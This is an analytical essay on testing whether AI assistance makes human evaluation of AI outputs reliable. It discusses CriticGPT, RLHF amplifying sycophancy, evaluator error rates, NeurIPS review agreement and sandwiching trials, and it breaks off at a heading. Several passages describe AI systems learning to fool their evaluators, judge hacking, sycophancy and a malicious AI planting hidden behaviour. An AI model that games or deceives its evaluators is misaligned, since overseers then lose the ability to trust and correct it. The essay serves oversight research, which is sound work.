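# Testing Whether AI Assistance Makes the Evaluation of AI Outputs Reliable

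## What it means for an evaluation to be reliable

Companies that build AI systems depend on people to judge whether an answer is correct, which of two answers is better, or whether a piece of code is safe to run. As the outputs grow longer and more technical, these people increasingly get help from a second AI system that points out possible errors or argues for a verdict. This practice is called assisted evaluation. It belongs to a wider problem that researchers call scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI systems on tasks where they may outperform their supervisors. The meaning of scalable oversight has shifted a little. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues, who were concerned with making good use of limited human attention. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*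 (2022), by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, focuses on systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the relevant skills.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes a task in which ChatGPT had to write a Python function that opens only files inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's code worked out the full path of the requested file and checked that it began with "/safedir". The check looks right and works on the paths most reviewers would think to try, but it also allows access to a folder called /safedir_old, which begins with the same characters. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to write critiques of code, flagged the line and suggested a better check.

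With the critique, the reviewer has to decide whether a specific claim about a specific line is true, rather than search the code for a flaw. This is usually quicker, but not always. In a talk called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) recalled dismissing comments by OpenAI's code reviewer on her own code and realizing only after an hour of investigation that they were right. People also make the opposite error. OpenAI acknowledges that its critic sometimes describes bugs that do not exist, and that people sometimes give wrong ratings after reading about them.

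To measure how often the reviewer reaches the right verdict, an experimenter needs the ground truth, which is the correct verdict on an output, known to the experimenter and hidden from the evaluator. This is easy to get for the /safedir function, since anyone can create the second folder and test it, but harder for many other outputs. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk he gave after leaving OpenAI, Leike (2024) described the supervision of AI on hard tasks as a yes-or-no classification problem in which nobody has the correct labels. Agreement among evaluators is a poor substitute for ground truth. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share the same bias, which checks based on agreement will not remove. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that experts themselves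 disagree on some research questions, so the ground truth is in doubt there as well.

### How verdicts become a training signal

An evaluator's mistakes can affect an AI system's future outputs because developers train on her judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer, and then adjust the AI system so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. This procedure does not distinguish a preference for correct answers from a preference for answers that look correct. Random mistakes mostly add noise, but if evaluators consistently favor a certain kind of flawed answer, the system learns to produce answers of that kind.

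Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mechanism for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. In the standard model of preferences, raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the learned reward and σ the logistic function. Idealized training then makes each answer's probability proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where β measures how hard the developer optimizes. Suppose a system endorses a false belief in 10% of its answers and corrects it in the rest, and raters prefer the endorsement 60% of the time. The reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, so each unit of β multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.5. Although the raters' preference stays at 60%, the system endorses the belief in 14% of its answers at β = 1, 46% at β = 5 and 86% at β = 10. Real training is messier,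 but in the paper's computational experiments such reward gaps were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration considered.

Something similar may have happened in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI later judged that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, may together have caused the sycophancy. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy down. The case is only suggestive, because the raters were ordinary users and OpenAI had changed several things at once.

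### Three claims about assistance

The statement that AI assistance makes evaluation reliable can mean three different things, and each needs its own test.

The most modest reading of "reliable" is that people judge more outputs correctly with the assistant than without it. Testing this only requires comparing people's judgments in the two conditions against ground truth. Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, gave non-experts multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in specialized subjects. Individuals answered 57% correctly on their own and 75% when they could question a chatbot.

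Someone who has to rely on the verdicts needs to know whether they are accurate enough to act on, and an 18-point gain does not settle that. What counts is the errors that remain and what they cost. The published estimate for experts on the same questions is 90%. Even where the participants' pooled answer carried the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time, and Bowman and colleagues concluded that their results were not strong enough for high-stakes use. A test of this claim needs a threshold, preferably one that the experimenter fixes in advance, and the threshold depends on the use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want their automated reviewer to raise the findings that maximize

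P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

OpenAI let the reviewer that engineers see miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because engineers bypass a noisy tool. It made the opposite choice for the automated checks it uses in training. A test of reliability also needs many more items than a test of improvement. Showing with 95% confidence that a reviewer misses fewer than 1% of flaws requires about 300 flawed outputs without a single miss. Bowman and colleagues used 100 questions per condition, which is plenty for detecting a large gain but far too few for such a guarantee. Absolute accuracy already matters in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to use data on how AI agents have performed when deciding whether to relax the requirement for human approval,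 and those data can be no better than the evaluations that produced them.

The most demanding claim is that assisted verdicts stay accurate when a system is optimized for the evaluator's approval. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of flaws because she always notices four kinds and never notices a fifth, and all five are equally common. Training a system on her verdicts discourages the four kinds but not the fifth. If all the remaining flaws are of the fifth kind, she catches none, although she reviews as she did before. An experiment with a fixed set of outputs cannot reveal this drop, so the experimenter has to train a system against the assisted evaluator and then score its outputs with ground truth that was not used in training. If approval rises but the work does not improve, the result is judge hacking.

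Few studies go this far. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the CriticGPT paper, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) wrote that the ideal evaluation would compare systems trained by RLHF with and without critiques for the human raters. That was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better system. They noted that it might not, because critics can remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones. Even in his 2022 post *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike expected that models would at some point learn to fool their human evaluators.

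### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

Two rates describe a reviewer better than a single accuracy figure, which leaves out most of what one needs to know. The catch rate is the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects. For example, a reviewer with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% might evaluate two sets of 1,000 outputs, one with 5% of the outputs flawed and the other with half of them flawed.

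| | 5% flawed | 50% flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs submitted | 50 | 500 |
| Flawed outputs accepted | 10 | 100 |
| Sound outputs accepted | 855 | 450 |
| All outputs accepted | 865 | 550 |
| Flawed share of accepted outputs | 1.2% | 18% |
| Correct verdicts | 89.5% | 85% |

Her accuracy is nearly the same in both columns, but the flawed share of the outputs she accepts is about fifteen times higher in the right-hand column. In general, if p is the flawed share of all the outputs she reviews, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the flawed share of those she accepts is p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]. To keep that share at 1.2% when half the outputs are flawed, she would need a catch rate of about 99%. In the left-hand column, a reviewer who accepted every output without reading it would be right 95% of the time, more often than she is, but would catch no flawed outputs.

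Reliability therefore depends on what people submit as well as who reviews it. The volume of submissions also matters. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an agency whose applications triple while better screening halves its error rate, so the number of harmful approvals still rises by half.

The worked example holds both rates fixed while the mix changes, which is too favorable an assumption. Human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, as *Flow-by-Flow* also notes, so the catch rate may well be lower in the left-hand column than in the right. It can also depend on who produced the work, so a catch rate from one setting is weak evidence about the rate in another. Trębacz and colleagues found that their automated reviewer recovered more of the known bugs in code written by people than in code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding system, though they could test it only on bugs that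 people had already found.

Assistance can make raters more accurate on safe outputs and less accurate on unsafe ones, and an average can hide this. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 raters on eight sets of safety-related tasks, one of which asked whether an AI agent's plan was safe. On detailed unsafe plans, unaided raters were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for raters who saw three candidate answers from a model and 84.9% for raters whose model had split the task into parts and filled in most of them. On safe plans, assisted raters were more accurate than unaided ones. Assisted raters therefore raised fewer false alarms but also caught fewer unsafe plans, which probably makes a safety check worse overall. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so the assistance may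 not account for all of the differences.

### What a fair test has to compare

A test of assistance needs to compare at least the unaided person, the model alone and the assisted person. All three must judge the same or comparable items, and the person must have equal time with and without assistance.

A study of AI assistance needs to compare the assisted person with both the unaided person and the model alone. Experimenters are more often tempted to skip testing the model alone, but without that test a study can credit people with work that the model did. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the majority vote of three unaided raters was right on 62.5% of items, and the model Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers were right on 61.7%, below both. If the assisted person does no better than the model, then on average her review has added nothing to the model's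 verdict.

Having both baselines also lets the experimenter separate the items the model gets right from those it gets wrong, where a human reviewer is most useful. With the method that split tasks into parts, which used the model Gemini, overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but raters' accuracy on items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a milder version of this pattern on items where the model's confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, with no statistically significant gain where it was wrong.

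Over-reliance means accepting an assistant's verdict when it is wrong, and it does not always cancel the benefit of assistance. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) counts over-reliance as the cases in which assisted reviewers of court judgments followed a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided reviewers had got right. The assisted reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its wrong advice.

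Experimenters most easily neglect to compare the time people spend. An assistant may help only because people look at the output for longer or check it a second time. Leike's 2022 post proposed a design that deals with this by keeping the evaluators and the model the same, varying only the form of assistance, and recording both accuracy and the time taken. Bowman and colleagues set a five-minute limit on one of their two tasks but none on the exam questions, where conversations with the chatbot averaged about eleven turns. Some of the gain on the exam questions could come from extra effort, although more time alone probably does little for someone who lacks the relevant knowledge.

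McAleese and colleagues partly tested whether a second look alone would lower ratings. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, and where it reported a problem, they asked people to look again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, the rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time, so a second look by itself does not explain the 24% rate. But CriticGPT had selected the answers that people reviewed with critiques, and these presumably contained more faults to begin with. There was also no independent ground truth to confirm that the lower ratings were correct.

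Researchers have approached these questions with several kinds of evidence. The loosest is analogy with peer review, cryptography and other fields, used to argue about whether checking work is easier than producing it. In sandwiching trials, participants work on tasks that more knowledgeable experts can check, and the experts supply the ground truth. In other experiments, researchers plant errors so that they know which flaws are there to be found. In debate trials, a judge who does not know the answer hears two opposing advisers, and further studies compare kinds of assistance with one another. Most of this work is about whether accuracy rises. To study what happens under optimization, developers train a system against the evaluator. Records from regular use in software and medicine provide evidence on whether people can act on the verdicts. For tasks that nobody can check, any conclusion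 has to be extrapolated from checkable ones.

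## Arguments from peer review, cryptography and other fields

Leike's optimism in 2022 depended partly on the general principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it. He wanted to build an AI system that does alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and to have people evaluate the results with AI assistance. The plan saves little effort if checking research is as hard as doing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he supported the principle with examples from computer science, games, consumer products, employment and academic publishing. He acknowledged that these examples do not prove the principle holds for alignment research, though he thought they strongly suggested it.

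### Fields where checking looks easier than doing

The example from computer science is the most exact. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes, and P is the class of those it can quickly solve. In the satisfiability problem, the task is to decide whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Checking a given combination only requires substituting the values. Finding one can be far harder, since a formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 combinations and no known method always avoids a search that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are harder to solve than to check.

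Checking is only easy here when the answer is yes. If no combination works, no known kind of short proof can always show it. The same asymmetry matters for safety, because saying that a program has no security holes is a claim about all possible inputs. A reviewer can quickly confirm the /safedir_old problem once someone points it out, but she can't confirm as quickly that the function has no other problem. If the analogy holds, people should make almost no mistakes in checking a solution that comes with a complete proof, whoever wrote it. Leike mentions an AI that proves formal mathematical statements, since a simple program can check every proof.

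Outside mathematics, much of the difficulty lies in stating the problem. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) gives the example of someone who outsources part of an app and gets back a large piece of code. She could in principle verify it formally, but writing down what she wants in a formal language may take as much work as writing the code. Wentworth concludes that most real-world problems are outside NP, including choosing the refrigerator that best fits one's long-term values. A reader objected that choosing a refrigerator is not a computational problem of any class, because nobody has defined what counts as a correct answer. On either view, complexity theory does not predict how well people make such choices.

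Leike observes that most of a sport's audience can tell who is ahead, although few of them could play at that level. This applies to sports worth watching, which are a biased sample of tasks because people do not watch sports they cannot follow. Many of these sports also have a scoreboard that shows who is ahead. Chess is a better test because, as Leike notes, a position can be hard to judge. An experimenter could show amateurs positions from grandmaster games and compare their judgments with a strong chess program's. If the amateurs did well only when one side had more pieces, the sport analogy would be evidence of easy evaluation only for tasks with something like a visible score.

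Buyers can compare smartphones that they could never build. Leike's own counterexample is nutritional supplements, which often lack the claimed ingredients or benefits because buyers can't check them without laboratory equipment. Wentworth thinks that most products are more like supplements. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, he would usually find flaws that he had not noticed but would have paid to avoid. Companies have little reason to fix flaws that do not affect what people buy. In one reader's experience, by contrast, popular products usually turn out to contain good ideas that the buyer had not noticed. Testing this disagreement would be expensive, because specialists would have to examine a random sample of goods in depth and buyers would have to say which flaws mattered to them.

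Leike makes an economic argument from employment. Companies spend much less effort judging employees' work than the employees spend doing it. If these judgments were worthless, he argues, promotions and firings would be essentially random, and companies that skipped the judgments would do better. This shows at most that the judgments beat chance. Managers also see the consequences of someone's work over months or years, whereas a person who rates an AI output for training often sees only the output. Even seeing the consequences may not be enough to judge someone's work. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. When it fails, the worker who built one connector cannot tell whether his part was to blame. For the analogy to be informative, managers would have to rate pieces of work before anyone knows the outcome, and someone would have to check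 how well the ratings predict it.

Leike also names tasks for which the principle fails. It is easier to write your signature than to judge whether a given squiggle is your signature. It is easy to encrypt or hash a picture of a dog (hashing turns a file into a short string from which nobody can practically recover it), but very hard to tell whether a string of data came from a picture of a dog. Two further exceptions are closer to the evaluation of AI. Someone may have constructed an output to exploit the evaluator's weaknesses, and even Go programs that play better than any human lose to simple exploits. A malicious AI could also plant a hidden behaviour in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible would approve the training code.

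The other exception is code that the reviewer can't safely run. If she suspects that a program will try to break out of its test environment, she has to judge it by reading, and Leike thinks that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether it has a given kind of behaviour. Researchers could easily measure how much running code helps reviewers find ordinary bugs by giving two groups the same flawed code, letting only one group run it, and comparing the catch rates.

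### How much NeurIPS committees agree

Academic peer review is the only one of Leike's analogies that includes numbers. In 2021 NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had two committees independently review the same random 10% of its papers. Neither committee knew about the experiment. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, if four reviewers spend three hours each. Yet the committees agreed on 77% of the papers, which he considers an incredibly high rate given how much less effort reviewing takes than writing.

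The figure is correct, but most of the agreement is what chance would produce. In *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (2021), Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, who chaired the program, report that the committees reached different decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. On average they accepted 22.7%. Two committees that held lotteries with this acceptance rate would both accept 0.227² = 5.2% of the papers and both reject 0.773² = 59.8%, so they would agree on about 65%. Agreement beyond chance is the share of the remaining distance to 100% that the real committees covered:

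(0.770 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649) ≈ 0.34

On this scale, 0 means no better than a lottery and 1 means perfect agreement. An earlier experiment in 2014 had a similar result. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) gives its full counts.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
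| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Agreement | 74% | 77% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 62.5% | 65% |
| Agreement beyond chance | 0.31 | 0.34 |

Most of the decisions the committees agreed on were rejections. Of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected 50.6%. The full report, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023), concludes that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review process again. The 580 papers that neither committee accepted include most or all of the 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews. Without the withdrawn papers, agreement would be about 73%, and agreement beyond chance about 0.31.

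Leike also wrote that committees agree 94% of the time on papers chosen for talks or other special presentation. This figure is even less informative, because the committees chose only about 3% of papers, and two committees choosing 3% at random would also agree about 94% of the time. One committee chose 29 papers and the other 25, with three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that this is a 3% improvement over chance.

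Leike compared the 77% favorably with the rate of agreement among OpenAI's raters, which was 70 to 80%. If those raters were choosing between two answers, as in RLHF, they would agree about 50% of the time by chance, and their agreement beyond chance would be between 0.4 and 0.6. That would make them more consistent than the conference committees, although their tasks were probably much easier.

The raw numbers may make peer review look worse than it is. Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. The disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16% if we exclude cases where a committee had marked its decision as one that could easily have gone the other way. Some authors also put more effort into answering the committee that liked their paper, which may have pushed the two decisions further apart. But in other cases, which matter most for judging whether reviewers catch errors, one committee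 found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or closely related earlier work that the other had missed.

Two committees can agree on a paper and both be wrong. If 22.7% of papers deserve acceptance and the committees make their mistakes independently, the observed agreement implies that each committee accepts about 68% of the deserving papers and 9% of the others. If the committees share mistakes, they are less accurate than this, but we can't tell from the agreement figures by how much. Leike's conclusion was limited to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. The committee's decision defines success at that task, so it can't be wrong in the way that a verdict on a proof can.

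Leike is still right that 12 hours of reviewing produced more than noise. Researchers can test, without a second committee, whether those hours are enough to find serious errors by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers find. The results would be more informative about AI-written papers if some of the authors tried to get bad work accepted, since the NeurIPS authors were mostly trying to write good papers.

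### Selecting for what looks good

Commenters had raised several objections earlier in 2022 on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum post that linked to Leike's proposal for an AI alignment researcher. One wrote that if developers optimize research proposals to look promising to a human reviewer, they automatically reward proposals that fool the reviewer. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. On this view, comparing evaluation with generation doesn't address the problem, because a reviewer may be much quicker than an author and still reward the wrong thing.

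Another commenter replied that the size of the problem depends on the field. They argued that recognizing good work is much easier than producing it in mathematics, physics and computer science, and that alignment research is somewhere between these fields and ones that depend on complicated judgments. The critic answered that evaluation is easy only in fields that have found precise formulations of their main concepts, and that alignment research has not found them. The reply was that people can recognize a good formulation more easily than they can invent one, and that "recognition is not trivial" is a much weaker claim than "recognition is as hard as generation". I think the reply is right about the relative difficulty, but it does not answer the original objection, because a reviewer who is better at recognizing good work than at producing it can still be fooled.

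In the same exchange, the second commenter conceded that fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work when evaluations are short, but expected good work to quickly become easier when evaluations are long and well-informed critics point out holes. An experimenter could test this by training systems against reviewers with different amounts of time and assistance, on tasks with known answers, and measuring whether the share of correct work among approved outputs rises as the evaluation becomes more thorough.

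A commenter in the thread made a more pessimistic argument based on counting. Suppose that, of all strings of 10,000 bits (roughly the length of a 200-word text), 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2^100 of these are correct. A system that picks a promising proposal at random has a 2^100 / 2^200 = 2^−100 chance of picking a correct one. Each bit of selection halves the number of candidates, so the developer needs another 100 bits of selection for correctness. Selecting harder for proposals that look promising cannot supply these bits, although the commenter thought it plausible that something else could.

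Giving the reviewer more time helps only to a degree. In the commenter's illustration, 2^300 proposals might pass the quick check in a training run, 2^250 might pass a day of thought by a leading expert, 2^200 a month of thought, and 2^150 five years of thought. Even after five years, only one in 2^50 of the proposals that passed, or about one in 10^15, would be correct. These numbers are invented, but another commenter made the same point without numbers, arguing that being correct is a complicated extra requirement, so there must be vastly fewer proposals that look good and are good than proposals that merely look good.

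The main reply was that the argument would apply equally to human work. A person could write just as many convincing but wrong proposals, yet people who try to write good proposals produce correct ones more often than once in 2^100 attempts. The commenter who gave the numbers had already allowed for this, saying that truth-seeking people reach only a tiny part of the space of persuasive ideas and that most of this part is true. So the number of possible documents matters less than how likely the author is to write each one.

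This also holds for a trained system. Suppose half of the convincing proposals a system writes are correct before it is trained for approval. If reviewers rate correct and incorrect ones equally highly, half will still be correct after training. If reviewers rate the incorrect ones slightly higher, their share grows, as in the example of sycophancy. An experimenter can measure both the starting share and the difference in ratings on tasks with known answers, but can't learn either by counting possible documents.

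### Why human authors are easier to trust

People who evaluate a colleague's research usually have reason to believe that she tried to get it right. A commenter in the thread pointed out that human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but nobody is likely to have selected them for looking secure while being insecure. Reviewers therefore rely on the author's good intentions even when they could not tell a safe proposal from an unsafe one.

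In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, part of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can check the equations, but she can also ask who wrote it and how. Most real evaluations combine the two. Evidence about the process is harder to get for AI systems, so the evaluation of their outputs has to be better. Peer review, hiring and shopping all involve some trust in the producer, so their success may overstate how well people can judge outputs alone.

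This weakens one of Leike's arguments for his plan. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, he writes, human researchers would be in trouble too, because whoever found a solution could not convince anyone else to use it. One commenter thought it more likely that people would be convinced too easily, by informal arguments with hidden flaws. Another suggested that people could adopt proposals from researchers with a good record on other problems. Human research might therefore work reasonably well even if nobody could evaluate it on its content alone, but the same would not be true of research by an AI without a comparable record.

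The analogy with honest authors might carry over if the AI learned to write as human researchers do. A commenter proposed training systems to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding them for good ratings, which would remove the incentive to fool the rater. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether an AI trained to imitate a particular researcher would keep behaving like that researcher on problems where nobody can check its work, but he thinks we could learn a good deal from experiments on its behaviour. The analogy also has a simpler, testable consequence, which is that reviewers should catch fewer flaws when an author has tried to hide them than when the same kinds of flaws arise by accident.

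### Cryptography and philosophy

The commenter who thought that people are too easily convinced cited cryptography and philosophy, where experts have accepted arguments that later turned out to have serious flaws. The commenter then asked how reviewers would know when they had looked for hidden flaws long enough to justify running the system.

The respondent in the thread said there is basically no question that recognizing a good cryptosystem is easier than making one. It is also easier to recognize an attack than to devise one, and easier to recognize a good argument that a formal definition is inadequate than to think of it. People often make mistakes in all of this, but that does not make recognition as hard as generation. The respondent also thought that many of the historical failures involved fairly obvious gaps, which cheap AI labour could have helped researchers find and close.

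The critic answered with the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Before anyone could judge such a system, cryptographers had to discover the attacks it must withstand, such as differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker studies how differences between inputs affect the outputs. The critic guessed that designing AES, given this knowledge, took perhaps 10% as much effort as acquiring the knowledge. And nobody has proved AES secure. If cryptographers learned to recognize a secure system with certainty, finding one might be trivial compared with the work of learning to recognize it.

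Much of this disagreement comes from counting different things as evaluation. Checking a particular attack is usually easy, and so is comparing two designs against known attacks. Establishing that no attack exists is harder, and it includes discovering new kinds of attack. An AI assistant can turn part of the hard task into the easy one by proposing attacks for the reviewer to check. Critiques should therefore help a great deal with flaws that the assistant can find, but an assistant's report that it found nothing would justify much less confidence. An experimenter could test this with cryptosystems that have a known but obscure weakness, comparing how often reviewers find the weakness without help, how often they confirm it when an assistant describes it, and how often they approve the system after the assistant has missed it.

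The critic conceded that cryptography is easier than alignment and that philosophy may be the better comparison. Philosophy has no equivalent of a working attack, which proves that a cryptographic scheme is broken, so philosophers can keep disagreeing about whether an objection succeeds. This also limits what an experiment could show. Experimenters can plant a fallacy in a philosophical argument and see whether readers find it, but they have no known correct answer for whether the conclusion is true.

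### A strong claim and a weaker one

In the same thread, Leike distinguished two versions of his principle. The strong version is that people can tell all good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. If so, RLHF should be enough, at least conceptually, to build a first useful AI alignment researcher. Leike thought the strong version was unlikely to be true, though he was not certain. The weaker version is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He was generally optimistic that this would be enough to supervise alignment research by systems better at it than people are.

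For the strong claim, Leike considered it much more important to reject bad proposals than to accept every good one, because a developer can use more computing power to generate more proposals. This reasoning holds if the reviewer never accepts a bad proposal, but a fallible reviewer who rejects many good proposals has to catch more of the bad ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 proposals are sound, and that a very strict reviewer rejects 99% of the flawed proposals and 90% of the sound ones. She accepts 10 sound proposals and 99 flawed ones, so 91% of what she accepts is flawed. Generating twice as many proposals doubles both numbers and leaves that percentage the same. To bring it down to 1%, she could miss only about one flawed proposal in 100,000.

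The weaker claim is more plausible. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, Leike supports it with code review, where confirming a reported bug is much easier than finding it. But evaluation can be easier than generation and still be unreliable. A reviewer might need only 1% of the author's time but miss a tenth of the serious flaws. Her approval would then be a poor basis for a decision in which one missed flaw could be disastrous.

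A reader of Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* complained that the post attacked the claim that verification is easy, when people actually claim that it is easier than generation. Wentworth replied that he did not need most properties to be hard to verify, because even one property of a system that is hard to verify and necessary for people to survive is enough to prevent them from safely delegating the work. This is a good answer to anyone who infers that delegation is safe because verification is easier than generation. It does not show that a particular system has such a property, or that assistance could not make the property easier to verify.

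Experimenters can test the strong claim more directly than the weaker one. A single convincing but flawed proposal that reviewers accept refutes the strong claim in its absolute form, while even a long series of successes only puts an upper limit on the error rate. Testing the weaker claim first requires a way to compare skill at evaluating with skill at generating, which have no common scale. A practical test would be whether an assisted team can reliably tell good work from bad when the work is beyond what the team could have produced itself in the same time.

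### Research with and without experimental feedback

Analogies with other fields suggest that evaluation is easy for tasks that resemble mathematics and hard for tasks that resemble philosophy. Alignment research includes both kinds, so Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. Evaluation is easiest in fields where a single number measures progress, such as how well a model predicts text. Most empirical science lacks such a number, and scientists have to judge whether an experiment was worthwhile and how to interpret it. But they can test predictions derived from an interpretation, and sometimes they can check the mathematics. Carlsmith thinks that people have a fairly good record of evaluating this kind of research.

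He contrasts empirical research with conceptual research, in which people can only think and argue, without ever seeing the answer. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate. He believes people have made progress in these fields, but their persistent disagreements make him doubt how reliable human evaluation is there. In alignment, he counts much experimental work on existing models as empirical. His examples of conceptual work are developing overall safety strategies, arguing about threats that nobody can yet test, and the early proposals for scalable oversight, including debate. A topic can move from one category to the other, as scalable oversight did when models became good enough for experiments.

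The boundary is also less clear within empirical science than the division suggests. Commenting on Marks's *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Richard Ngo objected that great science comes from new models and concepts that cannot be compared numerically with the old ones. If he is right, some of the most important empirical research also depends on judgments that get little immediate feedback from experiments. Carlsmith's category of normal science partly allows for this, since he does not claim that a number can replace scientific judgment. But his optimism about evaluating normal science may apply better to routine results than to new theories.

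Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research before conceptual research, and using it to improve evaluation methods. AI systems could run many experiments on forms of assistance, including forms that people have not thought of. He is cautiously optimistic that this can make substantial progress without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He is less sure how far assistance can extend an evaluator's abilities. He doubts, for example, that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided the task into small parts and listened to AI systems debate it.

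Someone could run an experiment close to that example, with string theorists supplying the verdicts. Testing the division itself would require questions that experiments have already settled. One group of assisted reviewers would see the experimental results, and another would rely on argument alone. If Carlsmith is right, assistance should help the reviewers with data more reliably, and those without data should remain more divided and more vulnerable to a persuasive but wrong assistant. This would still be an imperfect stand-in for conceptual research, because questions that experiments have settled may differ from those they cannot settle.

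## Trials on tasks that experts can check

In a sandwiching experiment, the experimenter chooses a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group then tries, with the model's help, to reproduce the more capable group's judgments. For example, online workers might try to match the verdicts of string theorists. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, proposed this kind of trial in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021).

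### How a sandwiching trial works

Cotra's main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had learned from so much medical text that it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user. Someone without medical training has to find a way to get the model's best advice, and can't easily tell whether they have succeeded. Cotra wanted researchers to practice on tasks like this one, which she called fuzzy because no simple program can score the answers. Go isn't fuzzy, because wins and losses alone are enough to train a program that plays better than any human.

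In one of her proposed projects, researchers first train a model to translate between English and French with feedback from people fluent in both. They then try to reach the same quality with feedback only from people who are fluent in one language and barely know the other. In another project, people who can't code supervise a coding model. Models could help these people by explaining technical terms or summarizing relevant papers, and researchers could divide the problem among many people.

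The experts have to stay out of the process until the end. In the comments on her post, Cotra endorsed the rule that the training should use no data from experts. Without this rule, another commenter worried, researchers could get expert medical advice out of GPT-3 by training it on a large collection of such advice. That would work in the trial but be useless for a task that has no experts.

Bowman and colleagues organized the proposal into an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts try repeatedly to get the model to do the task well. They see its outputs but get no input from the experts, so they must decide themselves when the model's work is good enough. The experts then compare the result with a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers use this comparison to revise the method of supervision, and the non-experts start again.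 The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, because researchers could not run the outer loop on a task that nobody can check.

Each revision uses some information from the experts. A method that succeeds on medical questions after twenty rounds of revision may work only on medical questions, so the final test should be on a subject the researchers have not used before.

One commenter on Cotra's post doubted that the gap would close, because people have faced the same problem for centuries. When a business owner hires a lawyer to write a contract, only she knows what she wants from it and only the lawyer knows the law. The commenter expected that an owner who was also a legal expert would usually get a much better contract than the two could produce together. If so, a sandwiching trial might give better results on exam questions than on the fuzzy tasks Cotra had in mind, because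 the correct answer to an exam question does not depend on what the non-expert wants.

### Gap recovered

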